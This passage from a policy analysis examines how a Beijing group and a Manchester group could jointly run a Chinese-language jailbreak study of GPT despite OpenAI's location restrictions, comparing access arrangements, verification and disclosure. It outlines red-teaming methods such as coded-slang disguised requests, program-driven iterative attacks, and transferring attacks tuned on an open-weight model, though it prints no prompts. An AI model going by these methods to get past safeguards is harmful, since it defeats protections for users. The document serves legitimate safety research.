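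A well-organised team can do much better than that. The two groups' working days overlap by about two hours if the Beijing group stays until 7 p.m. On a video call, they could get through six rounds in that time and finish in a week. The Beijing group could also send 40 versions at once, but it would have to write them all before seeing any replies.

Most of the delay disappears if a program writes the attacks. The Beijing team can write the program and the Manchester team can run it, and the program automatically uses each reply to produce the next request. A Manchester researcher who grew up with Chinese internet slang would also help a lot. The loss is therefore greatest for teams whose Chinese-language expertise is all in China and whose attacks depend on human judgement.

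### Judging the replies

Suppose the attacks succeed in 900 of the 3,000 disguised requests, or 30%. GPT sometimes answers in the same coded language, and an automated judge that can't decode it scores the answer as nonsense. If the judge misses a third of the successes this way, the study reports 600 successes, or 20%.

*Who Judges the Judges?* notes that researchers have done little to test how well automated judges handle Chinese disguises. The Beijing group could help a great deal with this without API access. Manchester could send it a few hundred stored replies, which people in Beijing could score by hand to find the judge's errors.

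Correcting the judge is harder because someone has to change its instructions and rerun it many times. Many judges are closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues used in their audit of shadow APIs. A joint team can avoid the problem by running identical copies of an open-weight judge, such as a Qwen model, in both places.

The team might also want to train a small judge model on GPT's replies. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers from using outputs to develop competing models, except for models that mainly classify data and that the customer doesn't distribute to third parties. The judge may not compete with OpenAI, but a cautious university lawyer could still tell Manchester not to send it to Beijing.

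### Replication and disclosure

If Beijing had its own account, it could repeat all 3,600 requests with its own program. If Manchester measured a success rate of 30% and Beijing got 12%, the groups would know before publication that something was wrong. One of them might have used the wrong settings, or OpenAI might have mistaken one group for a distiller and given it weaker replies.

If only the Manchester researchers have API access, they can repeat the test but may well repeat any mistake they made. Their Beijing colleagues can check the scores and the arithmetic, but they have to trust that the replies came from GPT. A group in Toronto could still replicate the study after publication, but the team loses an independent check by the Beijing researchers, who understand the attacks best.

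Before publishing, the team should tell OpenAI about any attack that works, which either group can do by email. If OpenAI then releases a fix, the team has to test whether a small change of wording defeats it. The Beijing group is best at inventing such changes but can't try them, so the two groups have to exchange overnight messages again.

Chinese law may complicate this exchange. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. If it does, the Beijing team could report an attack to OpenAI but couldn't first send it to the Manchester team, the only partner able to test it.

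### One account for two groups

Manchester's account is also at some risk. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak study tries to do. Breaking this clause removes the agreement's usual protection against claims for indirect damages. Elsewhere, OpenAI invites research on misuse and red-teaming, so it evidently doesn't want to ban every such study, but Manchester still relies on OpenAI not enforcing the clause.

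If OpenAI suspends the account, both groups have to stop. Suppose an account has a 10% chance of suspension during the study. With two accounts and independent risks, the chance of losing both would be:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The real chance would be higher than 1%, because both accounts would send the same suspicious requests. A second account would still help if OpenAI closed the first over a payment problem or a misread IP address.

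A single account also makes the partners less equal. The Manchester team decides when to run a test, pays for it and sees every result first. If the partners fall out, or the Manchester professor loses interest, the Beijing team has the prompts and stored replies but cannot continue testing GPT.

### Who can join the researcher programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both support outside researchers, but a researcher who stays in Beijing gets little from their programmes.

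OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, for research on responsible deployment and risk. That would pay for the invented study almost 28 times. Applicants need an active affiliation with a university, research organisation or non-profit in a country where OpenAI supports its API, which makes Manchester eligible but not Beijing. A Chinese scholar visiting Manchester could probably apply through the university, but the credits belong to the approved account and institution, so the scholar couldn't take them to a new employer.

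Applying to the programme isn't much faster than working through an overseas partner, since OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year and then takes about four to six weeks to issue awards. The programme also doesn't exempt safety researchers from OpenAI's usage policies, even though OpenAI lists misuse and robustness among the topics it wants to support. Researchers who lose their accounts have to appeal like anyone else.

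Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $20,000 a month in credits, but at its launch it excluded applicants from China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to safety research. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that candidates must have the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada. Chinese citizens can meet that condition with a suitable British visa, for example, but researchers in Beijing without work rights in any of the three countries are ineligible. Between 25% and 50% of earlier fellows received a job offer from Anthropic, so researchers who can't take part also miss a route into the company's safety teams.

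OpenAI has since added ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme that offers model access, training and support for scientific work, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The programme seems better suited to scientists who want to use ChatGPT than to those who want to test it.

### Why joint teams may choose other models

A joint team that wants both groups to run every test has to choose models that both can access. This favours open-weight models, and Chinese researchers do use more of them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and identified about 157,000 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. The table covers papers from 2026 that used only one family of models, and its figures are statistically adjusted for other differences between the papers.

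| Model family used | Papers with a Chinese institution | Papers with no visible link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| All open-weight | 52.1% | 27.7% |

The restrictions may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Chinese researchers who couldn't access GPT could have chosen Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma as well as Qwen, yet they used non-Chinese open-weight models slightly less than other researchers did. Dunivin mentions cost, performance and language coverage among the possible influences.

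Funding may also influence which models researchers use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) found that research in China had the highest share of public funding and relied least on models available only through an API. Grants of computing hardware were associated with more use of open-weight models, and cloud credits from companies with more use of closed ones. A Beijing laboratory with its own chips might prefer Qwen even if OpenAI lifted its block.

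GPT is hard to leave out of comparisons between models. Dunivin found it in 64.6% of the 2026 papers that used several model families, just ahead of Qwen. A joint team that drops GPT can still publish a sound study, but readers will find it harder to compare with the rest of the field.

Slow exchanges between partners can also make a study out of date, since a newer GPT may appear while the team is still adapting its attacks to the old one. But a paper's use of an old model is weak evidence that its researchers lacked access to a newer one. *PACEbench* used Claude 3.7 instead of Claude 4 because the older model did better in initial trials and the newer one cost too much to test repeatedly.

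### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rival countries could do together. They consider four dangers of joint work: advancing AI capabilities in general, helping one rival catch up, exposing secrets about other sensitive technology, and giving someone a chance to plant a backdoor or misuse shared resources.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification and shared protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other areas. Verification means technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, and shared protocols include common definitions of an AI incident. Joint evaluations are harder because testers may need privileged access to the models and to each other's systems, and because techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can also help a rival improve its own. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against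 joint evaluations, though, and they expect international teams to be especially useful for testing models in several languages.

The hypothetical study meets these standards fairly well. It needs no secret knowledge of power grids or weapons if the groups choose their requests carefully. The attacks are the sensitive part, but they would teach a Chinese developer little about making a stronger model.

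The next table shows what each replacement would restore.

| Arrangement | Can Beijing repeat the test on GPT? | How fast can Beijing adapt an attack? | Whose consent does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester runs the queries | No | Days to weeks | Nobody's, if the groups respect the terms |
| Sponsored access for vetted researchers | Yes | Hours | OpenAI's |
| Signed replies | No, but it can check where the replies came from | Days to weeks | OpenAI's |
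| Small quota for verification | In part | Days to weeks | OpenAI's |
| Shared test run separately | No | Hours, but only on models it can reach | Nobody's |
| Open-weight substitute | No, but it can repeat the test on the substitute | Hours, on the substitute | Nobody's |
| Visit to a supported country | Yes, during the visit | Hours, during the visit | The host's |
| Government-run test site | Yes, at the site | Hours, at the site | The developer's and several governments' |

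### Letting the partner abroad run the queries

This arrangement can fit within OpenAI's services agreement, which gives the customer ownership of the outputs and contains no general ban on showing them to a co-author in China. Sharing a login or an API key with that co-author would breach the agreement.

It can be hard to tell when a Western partner's help becomes access for the Chinese team. If the Beijing team emails 3,600 prompts and the Manchester team checks them, runs them and returns the results, the Manchester team is the user. If the Manchester team builds a web page that forwards to GPT whatever someone in Beijing types, that person is an end user of the Manchester team's application under the agreement, and the location rule applies. A video call in which the Beijing team dictates each new prompt falls somewhere between these cases. The Manchester team still enters the prompts,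 but the Beijing team gets almost everything that direct access would give it, so a careful team would ask OpenAI first.

The choice of Chinese partner also matters, because the agreement bans use of the service "for the benefit of" anyone on an American restricted-party list. One such list is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Beihang University in Beijing for many years. If Manchester partnered with Beihang, it could break the agreement even if it ran every query itself and never shared an API key. In April 2026, OpenAI approved a version for American government customers that kept the geographic and trade clauses.

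With Claude, the groups would face more uncertainty, because Anthropic hasn't published a rule for joint academic work.

This is the only arrangement in the table that lets a team test GPT straight away without anyone travelling. But most of the losses described above remain, because only Manchester has an account. The team can reduce them by agreeing in writing to send Beijing every raw reply, including those from failed runs, on the day of the test.

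### Sponsored access and a safe harbour

OpenAI could let a few named researchers in China use the API under special conditions. It already checks that applicants to its researcher programme and their institutions are legitimate, so it would mainly have to replace the requirement to be in a supported country. Manchester could vouch for the Beijing group as its sponsor. Each researcher would have a separate key and a monthly limit of perhaps 10,000 requests, and would have to report working attacks before publishing them. The invented study would use just over a third of one month's limit.

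OpenAI still couldn't see where the transcripts went after they reached Beijing. The sponsor could promise to watch the project, but a professor in Manchester can't inspect a server in China either, and many universities would refuse to accept responsibility for what a foreign partner does. Vetting also gives the developer some power over its critics, because a group that hoped to renew its access might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the developer.

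*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers address that last problem with two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test models in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure. Under the proposal, the company alone must not decide who has acted in good faith, a decision that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in their policies at the time.

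Both promises protect research by people who already have access, so neither would give the Beijing group an account. But they would help the joint study as it stands. The Manchester group would no longer have to fear that both groups could lose access because of a successful jailbreak. An independent judge of good faith would matter even more to a joint team than to others, since a developer worried about distillation might take any traffic designed in Beijing as a sign of bad faith.

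Developers could fairly object that a distiller can also claim to be doing safety research, so a safe harbour that covered anyone who made this claim would be easy to abuse. Requiring teams to register a study in advance, with the number and type of requests, would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down researchers who have just found a flaw by chance.

### Checking Manchester's results from Beijing

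Beijing's doubts about the origin of the replies have a partial technical solution that needs no account in China. OpenAI could sign each reply digitally:

1. OpenAI's server combines the prompt, the reply, the model version and the date into one record.
2. The server signs the record with a secret key that only OpenAI holds.
3. Manchester sends the record and the signature to Beijing.
4. Beijing checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails.

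No leading developer appears to offer this for ordinary API replies. It would suit the kind of cooperation Bucknall and colleagues consider easiest, because it would confirm a claim both groups already know about without revealing anything new about the model. They compare such limits on disclosure to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. They also warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification system, and suggest developing the system openly and rewarding people who find flaws.

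A signature wouldn't stop the Manchester group from running a request ten times and keeping only the most dramatic reply. The groups could prevent this by agreeing on the list of requests beforehand and asking OpenAI to number the replies, so that the Beijing group would notice if any were missing. A signature also wouldn't show that OpenAI had treated the account normally, because the company would sign its replies even if it had deliberately weakened them for a customer it found suspicious.

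A small quota for verification would catch more. OpenAI could let Beijing resend 100 randomly chosen attacks from its own address, with no further access. If the true success rate is 30%, the result from 100 requests will usually fall within this margin:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The Beijing researchers would expect to measure between 21% and 39%. They could therefore expose a serious mistake, such as a reported rate of 60%, but couldn't reliably tell 30% from 35%. One hundred requests would be almost useless to someone trying to distill the model, so this is the easiest form of direct access for a developer to defend. However, it wouldn't help the researchers develop attacks, and OpenAI would have to build and supervise a new service for very few users.

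### Shared tests and open-weight substitutes

The groups could also agree on the requests, attacks and judge, then test different models, with Manchester testing GPT and Beijing testing ByteDance's Doubao. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in writing a benchmark together. Sharing the software also has a precedent, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company) in a pilot test.

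A shared test makes the two groups' results easier to compare, but each group still has to trust that the other ran it properly. The test could also lose its value if its questions ended up in a model's training data, because a model that had learned to refuse those exact requests would look safer than it was. The groups could keep part of the test secret, but they would then have to agree on who holds that part.

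With an open-weight model, both groups can download the same file and repeat everything. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that current closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or interpreting models, and that better reported performance is usually no reason to choose one. Computing power needn't be a barrier, because commercial hosts run open-weight models cheaply, and public research services in the United States and Europe give free access to the inner workings of some of them.

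If this argument is right, researchers lose less from the restrictions than they might think, because they should rarely have relied on GPT. The argument is persuasive for studies of language models in general, but not for studies of GPT's own safeguards. Even GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, doesn't come with the filters and monitoring that OpenAI uses on its API.

The two approaches work well together. Beijing could use its 30 rounds to improve an attack on GPT-OSS and send Manchester only the best versions to try on GPT. This could reduce six weeks of overnight messages to a few days. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues similarly generated one type of attack with a small Llama model and then used it on other models. But an attack developed on one model may fail on another. If Beijing's best attacks on GPT-OSS don't work on GPT, the team can't tell whether GPT is safer or whether attacks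 developed on GPT itself would have succeeded.

### A test site in another country

Under OpenAI's location rule, two members of the Beijing group could travel to Manchester or Singapore and work on a host university's account. The 30 rounds would take only a day or two, and they could spend the rest of a fortnight repeating the main test themselves. For GPT, this solves more of the problem than any other arrangement a team can use today. But visas and flights would cost far more than the $36 of requests, and the visitors would lose access again when they went home. Anthropic's ban on Chinese organisations would probably prevent them from using Claude this way.

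A government could run a permanent site on the same principle. Researchers from both countries would use computers inside a secure building, the host would record every request, and staff would check what left it. Such a site could offer models that no developer would make available to Beijing over the internet, including early versions or versions with weaker safeguards. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, although they are close allies.

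The same features would make the site a target. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint testing may let a partner tamper with both the evaluation systems and the models. They suggest that rivals can avoid sharing sensitive information by starting with subjects such as false or biased content and leaving out cyberattacks. Joint studies of Chinese-language jailbreaks might be acceptable if the requests concerned ordinary fraud, but hardly if they concerned nerve agents.

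Governments have done much less together on AI than universities have. By April 2025, when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, the United States and China had held one dedicated meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and had agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A joint site is conceivable, since the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods of nuclear verification together during the Cold War, when hostility was much deeper. But Washington or the developers could close it by withdrawing the models, and Beijing could close it by keeping its researchers at home.
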